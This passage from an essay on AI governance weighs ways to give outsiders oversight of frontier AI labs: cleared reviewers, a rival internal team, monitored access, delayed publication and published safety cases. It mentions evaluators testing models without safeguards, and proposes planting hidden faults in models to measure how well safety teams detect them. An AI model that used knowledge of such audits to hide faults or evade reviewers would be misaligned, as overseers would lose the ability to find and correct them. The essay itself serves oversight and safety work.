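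| Rival internal team | Independence, to some extent, and feedback | Almost nothing | Same employer and similar training |
| Monitored access for many researchers | Independence and feedback | What the model can do, and perhaps some methods | Harder to prevent misuse |
| Delayed publication | Spread of findings | Older methods | Too late for the model concerned |
| Published safety cases | Leaders' wish to know, and spread of findings | Capabilities and known weaknesses | Readers can't test the evidence |

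Adding cleared reviewers is the easiest improvement, but the terms of their review matter, since the experts who reviewed Skipjack did not report on the flawed part of Clipper. Reviewers of an AI model need to do more than chat with it. Another comment on *Model access for third-parties* suggests letting them examine the model's internal workings and train it further, which can bring out behaviour that is normally hidden. In the same discussion, people noted that METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, while Apollo Research, another evaluator, had no access to Anthropic's Fable without its strict limits on AI research. A METR employee guessed that if a company refused necessary access to an unreleased model, METR would first complain to the company, and would also tell the government if it could not rule out a catastrophe. Reviewers who depend on a company's goodwill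 for their next project may hesitate to do that.

A rival internal team leaks the least information. Like Los Alamos, it would need its own budget and methods, and it should preferably report to someone who isn't responsible for the product. It could also train models with hidden faults and see whether the main safety team finds them, which is the same idea as planting errors in a manuscript. The company would then know how often its checks work, which it can't learn from models whose faults nobody knows. But somebody at the company would have thought of each planted fault, so the detection rate would probably be higher than for real faults.

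Kokotajlo proposes closely monitored access for at least 10,000 outside researchers, who could use the model but not download its weights. This would reveal what the model can do, and letting researchers train it further could also expose some of the company's methods. The comment on *Model access for third-parties* estimates that the added risk would be small if there were about one outsider with access for every five employees with access. At a company where 3,000 employees have access, that would be 600 outsiders. Since the first few hundred provide most of the independence, 600 people from varied backgrounds look like a better start than 10,000, who would add far more risk. They would need a promise that the company won't close their accounts or sue them for reporting a fault.

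Delayed publication suits failed research programmes and formal results, which stay useful for years. It helps little with faults in a model already in use. If a company waits 12 months to publish and releases a new model every four months, it will have released three newer models by the time outsiders read about a fault. Delay also doesn't fully address MIRI's worry, because an idea that makes AI more powerful may be just as dangerous a year later.

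Published safety cases do the most to make leaders face bad news, because a company finds it harder to ignore an objection that everyone can read. Kokotajlo also wants companies to let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission, which would have given someone like Woodruff at Livermore another way to object. From a safety case alone, outsiders can look for gaps in the argument but can't tell whether the test results are right, so it works best together with monitored access. Kokotajlo concedes that even then the same small group would make the final decision. Changing that would require giving someone outside the company the power to delay a release or stop internal use, which none of the five arrangements does by itself.
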